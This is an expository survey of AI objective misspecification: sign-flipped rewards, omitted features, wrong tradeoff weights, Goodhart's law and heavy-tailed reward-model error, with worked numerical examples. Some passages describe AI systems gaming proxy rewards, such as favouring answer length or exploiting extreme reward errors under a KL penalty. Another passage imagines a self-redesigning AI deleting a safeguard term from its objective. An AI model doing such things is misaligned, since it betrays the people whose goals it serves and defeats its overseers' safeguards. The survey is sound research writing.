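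A reward that points the wrong way doesn't always reverse what a model does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems using rewards that had little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer. Some of the models still became much better at mathematics. The researchers attribute the gains to training's ability to draw out reasoning a model is already capable of. A negative correlation is weaker than an exact flip, so this result doesn't contradict the GPT-2 case, but it shows that the sign of the reward alone isn't enough to predict what training will produce.

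### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives an extreme case in a thought experiment called SignFlip. An extremely capable AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's values, V, and its builders tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips one bit in its memory, so it maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with what people consider most evil. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the objective and compare results to catch human mistakes.

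Tomasik also gives a real case of an instruction that lost its negation. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that claimed to come from Google and told him to change his password. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done any harm.

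His calculation asks when it is worth giving an AI values that oppose suffering, considering suffering alone. Suppose that, without such values, the future would contain one millionth of the suffering that could possibly exist. At best, an AI that opposes suffering removes all of it. If its sign flips, it creates as much as possible. Let p be the probability of a flip, and set the maximum possible suffering at 1:

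- Without the values, expected suffering is 0.000001.
- With the values, it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p.

The values therefore make things worse in expectation if p is greater than one in a million. If the working AI would remove only half of the suffering, the break-even probability falls to about one in two million.

For somebody who wants to maximise something that is now rare, such as happiness, the same calculation gives a very different result. Suppose the future would contain a millionth of all possible happiness by default. A working AI would raise that to the maximum, while a flipped one would lower it to zero, a loss of only a millionth. Trying to build the AI is therefore worthwhile unless the probability of a flip is above 99.9999%. Happiness and suffering both start out rare, so they can rise much further than they can fall, which favours somebody who wants more happiness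 and works against somebody who wants less suffering.

SignFlip also makes a better description of values more dangerous. An AI that minimises V has no reason to torment insects if V ignores them, but if campaigners get insects included in V, the flipped AI will fill the universe with suffering insects as well. Tomasik considers which moral theory would be safest to program in. Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, and classical utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering, have the same worst outcome, so switching between them would not make a flip less dangerous. A theory that counted only happiness would be safer, because its worst outcome is a universe without happiness rather than one full of suffering.

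The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If the default future contained 1% of all possible suffering, the break-even probability would be about 1%. The calculation also assumes that a flipped AI would become as powerful as a working one without anyone stopping it. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering does good on balance, at least among people who can study such problems. He is less sure about writing that concern into an AI's objective.

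### Keeping the worst outcome out of the objective

To guard against such errors, Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes that an AI's design should be far from any design that would create a hyperexistential risk. This is a risk of something worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling up with paperclips. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule because it is one sign away from an AI that maximises −V. It is also open to extortion, since anyone who wants to threaten the AI could work out the most effective threat from V.

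One apparent remedy is to add a decoy term W to the AI's objective V, giving U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event count as the worst possible outcome. Arbital's example is a piece of paper bearing a particular long number computed from the word "Nopenopenope". If a stray bit flips the sign of U, the AI covers the universe in these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips.

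In the budget example, let q be spending on such papers, with each unit subtracting 2, so that U = √h + √f + √c − p − 2q. An agent with the correct sign spends nothing on q and behaves as before. If the sign of U flips, each unit of q adds 2 and each unit of pain adds only 1, so the agent spends all 10 on papers, and the true value is 0 instead of −10. But the decoy doesn't help if the flip is inside V. If only pain's sign is wrong, the agent still spends 9.25 on pain, and the true value is still −7.75.

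Arbital gives a different reason why the decoy fails. An AI that can redesign itself would work out that nobody would print the papers if W didn't make them a target. Deleting W from its next version would make the printing less likely and have no downside, so it would score higher under U than keeping W. V would then be unprotected in the next version.

A possible patch is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because W would help it prevent the event. The event needs enough weight to count as worse than torment, or a flipped AI would choose torment, but not so much that a working AI neglects everything else to prevent it. Both conditions can hold only if the event is easy to prevent.

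Yudkowsky's preferred solution is for early AI systems never to represent human values in full, and above all to leave out the parts that identify fates worse than death. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. People who label examples for it should give "everyone dies" and anything worse the same label.

This puts a floor under V at d, the value of everyone dying, so the system's objective never goes below d, however bad things get. If the sign is flipped, extinction and every worse outcome tie for the highest score, and the AI has no reason to seek out the worse ones. As with the budget that left out pain, a tie doesn't guarantee the milder result. But Arbital argues that torment is a small target, and that an AI is unlikely to hit it without aiming for it.

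Yudkowsky doesn't extend the principle to extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that could destroy it. Designers can only try to prevent that change. Similarly, a calculator that answers 34 is very close to one that answers −34, but nobody worries about this as long as the error doesn't happen.

Two readers of the Arbital page describe drawbacks of the floor. One argues that an AI that can't tell death from something worse won't try to avoid the worse outcome when those are the only choices. It also couldn't understand why a severely ill person might beg to die. The other reader doubts that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because preferences are comparisons. To learn how much somebody values being free of pain, the system has to compare it with being in pain. Yudkowsky accepts part of this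 and concludes that early systems shouldn't try to learn human values in general.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

Many people think sign errors are too obvious to be dangerous. The GPT-2 bug started a long argument about this in the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One commenter said that people would switch off an AI that did the reverse of what they wanted, as OpenAI did, and that it wouldn't learn fast enough to stop them. For an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on a flipped objective, the commenter put the chance of its killing everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and expected from experience that it would fail to learn anything.

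Another participant had started at roughly one in 3,000 and lowered that by a factor of ten in response to the argument. Tomasik's illustrative break-even point lies between the two estimates, so the disagreement matters to anyone who accepts his other assumptions. The argument for the higher figure was that this type of error had already happened once, at a major AI company. Other commenters replied that a real catastrophe would need almost everything else to go right, including an accurate description of human values and a very capable optimiser. One also expected developers to use checksums, which detect corrupted data, and doubted that anybody would put the economy under the control of a single network trained from start to finish on one reward.

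The objection from failure to learn is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 could already write fluently before it received the flipped reward, and the reward only redirected that ability. The commenter acknowledged that such a bug could do harm if engineers added a goal to a system that already knew a great deal, but doubted that AI would develop that way. Developers now do train language models on huge amounts of text before applying rewards, but they usually convey the goal through learned rewards and examples rather than an explicit formula for everything people value.

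How easy the error is to notice depends on which sign is wrong. If a model answers every innocent passage with obscenity, the first few samples show the error, and OpenAI missed it only because nobody was looking. An error in a term that rarely applies is much harder to find. In the budget example, tests on painless allocations would never reveal the flipped sign on pain. Testing is therefore a good safeguard against Tomasik's cosmic ray if it flips the sign during training, but a weaker one against a wrong sign on a rare kind of harm or a flip that happens after testing.

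### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the sign

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program can't determine people's objective from their behaviour alone, so engineers can't rely on such inference to avoid writing the sign themselves. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

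Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Give this planner the reward function −R. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A person who competently pursues a reward function R behaves exactly like a person who wants −R and systematically does the reverse of what would achieve it. Suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. In a standard model of imperfect choice, the odds of choosing tea are e raised to the power b × (tea's reward − coffee's reward), where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The model predicts 88% both when b = 1 and tea is better by 2, and when b = −1 and coffee is better by 2.

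More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without any assumption about the planner, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, since some planner would turn it into those actions. Whatever policy an AI follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under at least one of these reward functions.

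When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Some useless explanations are as simple as any that fit, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. They argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complicated than these, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

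In practice, programs that infer objectives get the sign right because their designers assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. In the tea example, that means requiring b to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational. The designers' assumption is sensible, but they have to supply it themselves, and getting its sign wrong would reverse everything the program infers.

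## Missing terms and wrong weights

An objective can have all its signs right and still leave out something people care about. Suppose a city uses a program to redesign its streets to make journeys as fast as possible, and nobody mentions trees. The objective neither penalises nor rewards trees, but they take up space that could hold another lane. The program therefore removes every tree whose removal would make journeys even slightly faster.

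The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org. He wrote that when an objective depends on only k of the n variables a system controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad, as it was for King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The extreme can be low or high. The street program would reduce the number of trees but increase traffic noise, because faster traffic is louder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists study a similar problem in contracts. An employer who can observe only part of a worker's effort, and pays for that part, may get less of the rest.

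### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's imagined mind without boredom is missing a term that rewards variety. Suppose the best experience it has found is worth 100 an hour and the next best is worth 99. The missing term would make it switch between them, but without it, every hour spent on the second experience yields 1 less than the first would. Looking for new experiences also takes time, and stops being worthwhile once a better find is unlikely. So the mind repeats the best experience for as long as it can.

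Yudkowsky argued that the usefulness of trying new things justifies only a limited amount of exploration. Most agents that maximise an objective would explore while it was useful, then keep using the best option they had found. He was answering an objection he expected from readers, that any intelligent mind would dislike repetition because trying new things is useful. In his view, the human wish for constant novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how people evolved.

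Readers disputed this in the comments under the title *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One argued that evolution might more easily produce a creature that explores forever than one that explores for a while and stops. Another thought an evolved alien species had a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and a machine built to maximise paperclips had a low chance.

Another objection in the thread was that human values resemble the scoring function of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The function had 8,000 parts, but if someone deleted them all, an engineer who knew the aim was to win at chess could work out a replacement. The commenter thought human values were also details that serve some further goal, and that a capable agent could recreate them. Someone pointed out in reply that this works only if the further goal is what matters. If Deep Blue had enjoyed the 8,000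 parts for their own sake, it would have lost something even if the replacement function won every game.

Both comments are right about some omissions. An agent that maximises people's health will protect their sleep even if nobody mentions sleep, because tired people get ill. But it will protect only as much sleep as health requires, and it has no such reason to protect music.

### When leaving something out is certain to do harm

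Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument about competing for resources into a mathematical model. They describe the world by L features, such as health or freedom. A state s lists the amount of each feature. People want more of every feature, so the true objective V(s) rises whenever any amount rises. A cost function C(s) also rises with each amount, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each feature i has a lowest possible amount, bᵢ. The proxy P counts only J of the features, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Neth calls this a subset proxy.

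Theorem 1 concerns an agent that keeps changing the world to raise P as far as possible. If the world settles at some state s*, then every feature k that P leaves out is at its minimum, s*ₖ = bₖ. To prove this, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The agent could reduce it slightly, which would lower the cost without affecting P and make room to increase a feature that P counts. That would raise P, so s* would not have been the best state for P.

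The proof assumes that every feature uses up some shared resource. It doesn't apply to a feature that uses none of that resource, or to one that helps produce what the proxy measures, such as sleep when the proxy is health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that minimising the omitted features isn't necessarily bad, because people might care so little about them that the exchange is worthwhile.

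Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the exchange must eventually become a bad one. The set of states that satisfy both C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ u, ignoring the lower limits bᵢ for now, must be compact for every number u. In this kind of space, a compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

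Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if every subset proxy, when maximised, can lower the true value without limit. More exactly, for every u, every continuous subset proxy P and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that if bₖ is below B, maximising P brings the true value down to u or lower.

The proof that compactness leads to damage extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that there is a state with the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. From that state, the agent can lower feature k slightly to raise a feature that P includes, provided k's lower limit allows it. This raises the proxy score above that of any state worth at least u. An agent that approaches the maximum of P therefore ends up in states worth less than u.

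Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as (∂V/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), the true value V added per unit of cost C when the feature increases slightly. They show that the condition holds if V and C are sums of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as that feature increases, and its marginal cost never falls below a fixed minimum. The agent then keeps increasing features that are already plentiful while reducing others that people value more as they become scarce.

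Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. The true objective is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the website starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 18, and no amount can fall below zero. If the system raises the first two equally, and takes equally from the other two once it runs out of spare resources, the true value climbs to its maximum of 20 when all four amounts are 5. The proxy score, revenue plus engagement, is only 10 at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the others are zero, which lowers the true value to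 14.1. In the researchers' own simulation, every pair of features the designers could have chosen ended in a loss.

### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness does not explain when maximising a proxy does harm. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true objective is x + y, neither amount can be negative, and the possible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

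If the world starts at (3, 3), the agent can at first raise happiness without reducing beauty, because 2³ + 2³ is only 16. After that, it has to reduce beauty to raise happiness further.

| Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The agent still makes the exchange, and people end up 1.75 worse off than they started. But if the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, the same final state is an improvement of 0.25.

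Compactness holds in both cases because the cost function and the true objective are the same, so it can't explain why one starting point leads to a loss and the other to a gain. In this sense, Neth finds compactness too weak. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if an omitted feature's lower limit is low enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to about −0.3, the agent would make people worse off even from (2, 2), and if it could fall to −10, the true value would end at −5.68.

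Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than zero, for example, the set of possible states worth at least zero includes every possible state, and with the lower limits ignored, that set extends downwards forever. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which keeps every score between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The agent behaves the same way, and people still rank the final state below the start at (3, 3), but compactness now fails.

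Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires every state with the highest possible true value to have more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with all the omitted features at their minimum, so it can't end in one of the best states, and regret is above zero. The happiness example meets this condition because the best state contains beauty. The condition fails when x + y is at most 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x the agent gives up lets it gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

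Actual Balance compares the result with the starting point instead of the best state. It holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and letting it fall to that minimum would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in exchange. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy must eventually make people worse off than doing nothing.

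These conditions are weaker assumptions about the true objective than compactness. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it already rules out any gain that could make up for losing the feature. It has to be checked case by case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no quantity of insignificant papers could be worth as much as the department's current research, the condition holds and the policy will eventually backfire. We can't tell from any of these results how soon that will happen, because the model doesn't limit how quickly or slowly the agent changes the world.

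Neth also uses regret to decide when a proxy is good enough. In the happiness example the regret is 2.40, so people should measure beauty and maximise the true objective if the resources this takes are worth less than that. If the resources are worth more, people do better with the proxy, although from (3, 3) they would do better still by changing nothing.

### When one good can replace another

In the budget example, ignoring freedom reduced the value achieved to 18% below the best possible when the true objective was the sum of the goods' square roots, and to zero when it was their product.

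The important difference is how heavily each objective penalizes having none of something, not whether it adds or multiplies its terms. The logarithm of h × f × c is log h + log f + log c, a sum that ranks all allocations the same way as the product. But as freedom runs out, √f falls only to zero, while log f falls without limit.

A guaranteed minimum therefore helps much more in the second case. Suppose a law requires the agent to spend a minimum amount on freedom, and the agent divides the rest equally between health and comfort.

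| Required spending on freedom | Share of best value kept, √h + √f + √c | Share of best value kept, h × f × c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 30% |
| 1 | 96% | 55% |
| 2 | 99% | 86% |

The two cases also diverge as the list of features grows. Suppose people care equally about 20 features and the specification leaves out one. The loss is about 2.5% with a sum of square roots, but still 100% with a product. In the product case, a longer list also makes a total loss more likely, because the engineers have more chances to forget a feature. If they have a 5% chance of forgetting each one, independently of the others, they will remember all 20 only 36% of the time.

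Yudkowsky claims that several human values, not only boredom, are essential in this way. He imagines an agent with every human value except concern for conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

### Every term present, at the wrong exchange rate

Engineers might list every feature of an objective correctly and still give the features the wrong weights. Neth gives the example of someone who knows that the true objective is a weighted sum of x and y, but has no idea what the weights are and so maximises x + y. An assistant can also get the weights wrong when it learns what people want by watching them. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she did so for her health, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that believes she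 preferred the taste will give too much weight to vegetables and cook them more often.

A wrong weight in an otherwise correct formula often does limited harm. Doubling comfort's weight in the sum of square roots lowered the true score by 6%. If the true objective is h × f × c and the agent maximises h × f × c², it spends half the budget on comfort and a quarter each on health and freedom, which lowers the true score by 16%. A formula of the wrong shape can do much worse. An agent that maximises h + f + 1.01c spends everything on comfort, because each unit of comfort scores slightly more than a unit of health or freedom. The product is then zero, even though freedom has almost the same weight in the proxy as health and comfort.

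Cross and colleagues worked out how bad this can get. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function of the features people care about that, like the true objective, increases with each one. The proxy and the true objective can differ only in how much of one feature is worth giving up for another.

They call a proxy η-catastrophic if maximising it ever harder leaves a true value of at most η, whatever the starting point or method. The frontier is the set of possible states where increasing any feature requires reducing another. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that if the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if V(s*) ≤ η for some state s* on the frontier.

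The proof has two halves. First, a tradeoff proxy always scores one state higher than another if the state has more of one feature and no less of any other, so an agent that maximises the proxy ends up on the frontier. Second, Cross and colleagues show how to build, for any point on the frontier, a tradeoff proxy that scores highest at exactly that point.

A tradeoff proxy can therefore do no worse than the worst point on the frontier. In the budget example with square roots, leaving pain aside, that point is spending everything on one good, which gives a true value of 3.16 out of a possible 5.48. With the product instead of square roots, the true value at that point is zero.

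Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but better ingredients mean fewer meals. Serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction is on the frontier, so some tradeoff proxy leads there. For instance, let m be meals and s be satisfaction, each between 0 and 1, with m² + s² at most 1. An agent that maximises m + 0.4s³ always prefers more satisfaction for a given number of meals, yet it chooses m = 1 and s = 0. Small amounts of satisfaction barely raise its score, and large amounts would require giving up too many meals. With a plain weighted sum, even a weight of 0.1 on satisfaction would lead the agent to choose s of about 0.1.

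The proxy's best state can be the worst possible one for people only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues draw one such shape, a rhombus that slopes down from left to right. A rhombus with the corners below behaves the same way if people want to maximise x + 2y and the agent maximises 2x + y.

| Corner (x, y) | True value x + 2y | Proxy score 2x + y |
|---|---|---|
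| (0, 10) | 20 | 10 |
| (6, 6) | 18 | 18 |
| (4, 4) | 12 | 12 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 20 |

The agent goes to (10, 0), the worst state in the rhombus, although both objectives value both goods. That state can be the worst because the agent cannot reduce x without increasing y. If it could throw goods away, (0, 0) would also be possible and would be worse for people, but no tradeoff proxy would lead there. Cross and colleagues describe sets like the rhombus as possible but "not terribly natural". Total catastrophe from wrong exchange rates should therefore be rare, but the theorem allows large losses in many ordinary cases, such as the restaurant. With the same two objectives, people would get 80% of the best value on a quarter-disc of radius 10, and 50% with a budget of x + y at most 10.

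### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

A proxy that includes only some of the features people value would be safe if the agent could leave the omitted features unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this by setting the proxy equal to the true objective with the omitted features fixed at their present amounts, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. But the agent has to avoid affecting features that nobody has listed for it, and there may be very many of them.

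They also consider letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain before anyone could react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. So they assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted features only when doing so increases the ones in the proxy. If the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivities, small increases in its score also increase true value. People can keep choosing new proxies as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. This guarantee no longer holds once the most sensitive omitted feature matters as much as the ones in the proxy.

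Combining the two ideas leads to the best state. At each step, the proxy counts only the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds everything else constant. Suppose the budget starts with 1 on health, 4 on freedom and 5 on comfort, for a true value of 5.24. Health is the most sensitive and comfort the least, so the agent trades between them until each has 3, which raises the value to 5.46. Freedom, still at 4, is now the least sensitive. Trading it against comfort leaves both at 3.5 and raises the value to 5.47, and further rounds approach the maximum of 5.48.

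Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature at some point, when they normally use proxies because they can't measure everything. To calculate sensitivities, they would also need to know how the true objective responds to each feature. The proof also relies on compactness, so it doesn't cover a true objective with a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests a less demanding method, chill optimisation, in which people have an agent maximise the best available proxy, stop it as soon as things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. In the happiness example, an agent that uses up spare resources first would stop at a true value of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But if it began by sacrificing beauty, things would get worse at once and people would gain nothing. The method also requires that people notice the decline and that the agent let them switch it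 off. The decline is difficult to notice if the harm is delayed or falls on something people can't measure, and even if they notice it, they may not know whether the agent caused it.

Another possibility is to use several proxies at once. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a family of proxies, each with its own data, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. The system is trained on some of them and then tested on the others. For instance, someone training a self-driving car to be safe and comfortable might leave a measure of comfort out of the training and check it afterwards. Neth cautions that every proxy in a set can leave out the same feature if nobody knows how to measure it.

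## Replacing the goal with something correlated with it

A school that pursues test scores is measuring something that has so far been correlated with education, which is a different error from leaving out part of education or giving it the wrong weight. Pupils who know more usually get higher marks, but that link depends on how pupils and teachers behave, and they may behave differently once marks are the target. In the budget example, reported comfort tracked actual comfort perfectly as long as nobody spent money on persuasion.

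The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways the link breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with height and basketball.

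In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high proxy score also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in the post's example is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties probably wouldn't be as good. A coach who knows only the candidates' heights should still pick the tallest, but shouldn't expect that player's skill to be as exceptional as their height.

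In the extremal case, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

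Causal breakdown happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. This problem disappears if you only choose among existing options instead of changing them.

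In the adversarial case, somebody else has a reason to destroy the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also tell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes an extremal case in which the correlation never changes, but limits on what is possible prevent the highest proxy scores from coming with a high goal. Suppose proxy and goal both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and no point can lie more than 5 from the centre. Choosing a higher proxy score brings a higher goal until the proxy reaches about 3.7 and the goal about 3.3. Beyond that, the boundary forces the goal down, until it reaches 0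 at the highest possible proxy score, 5. Only about one point in 10,000 has a proxy score above 3.7, so ordinary data would hardly show the problem.

### What the tails decide

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but was otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest proxy score scored 986, less than 2% of that.

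A proxy's correlation with the true value is a poor guide to the candidates that score highest on it. The proxy can be written as P = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the discrepancy, so P can be high because V is high or because X is high. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large values are more common.

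As an example with invented numbers, let V be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X be independent of V with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The correlation between P and V is then 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89, whatever the shape of X's distribution. The table compares a normal X with a heavy-tailed one whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + 4x²)².

| Proxy score P | Average true value, light-tailed X | Average true value, heavy-tailed X |
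|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is a slightly better guide. It then gets worse, and candidates that score 10 are on average worse than candidates that score 1. When X is normal, a candidate that scores 10 most likely has a V of about 8 and an X of about 2. When X is heavy-tailed, it much more likely has an ordinary V and an X of about 10. Since X is independent of V, a huge X doesn't indicate anything about V, so the average true value falls back towards 0, the average for a candidate picked at random. High scores are also more common when X is heavy-tailed, with about one candidate in 3,500 scoring above 5, compared with one in 260,000 when X is normal.

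*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns for independent V and X. If X is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold for P rises, the average true value of the candidates above it approaches the average of all candidates. If instead V has no upper limit, and the chance that X exceeds t + 1 divided by the chance that it exceeds t goes to zero as t grows, the average true value of the candidates above the threshold rises without limit.

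The literature has names for these outcomes, but the names have shifted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero among the top candidates, and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at the goal itself. In their terms:

- the benign form means that the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum;
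- the weak form means that the goal stays below some level short of its maximum;
- the strong form means that the goal falls to its minimum.

The light-tailed column is benign. The heavy-tailed column is strong in the 2024 sense, because the true value eventually falls as scores rise, but only weak in the 2025 sense, because the true value returns to average rather than falling to the worst possible level.

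El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form. If the correlation is ρ, they advise keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict when the goal can go much higher. In the heavy-tailed column, it would also mean keeping about half, but the average true value is highest when roughly the top 1% are kept.

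### Whether a penalty for straying helps

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original, as in the GPT-2 experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the original stays arbitrarily close to zero.

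The construction slightly raises the probability of outputs with extremely high reward. Suppose the reward error has the heavy-tailed distribution from the table. The probability that the original model produces an error above one million is about 3 in 10²⁰. If training raises that probability to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by 150, because errors in that range average 1.5 million, but the average true value hardly changes. The divergence is only about 0.0035, compared with about 10 in the GPT-2 experiments.

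This proves that such a model exists, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence. To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models and 16,000 texts that were more natural with one of them. The results looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found nothing that would earn much reward at a low divergence, but it couldn't cover every possible text. They also warn that future reward models might behave differently.

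Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety, because in practice the error is probably not independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normally distributed and the error averages zero for every value of V. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Error can raise the scores of only these mediocre candidates, so they make up almost all candidates with very high scores, and the average true value there returns to 0.

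El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value but a thicker tail where the true value is lower. Selecting harder then drives the average true value down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter tail can make the outcome worse. In their example, large errors occur mainly where the true value is close to its minimum of zero. Among cases where the measure exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m² for one error distribution and 1/m⁴ for another with a lighter tail.

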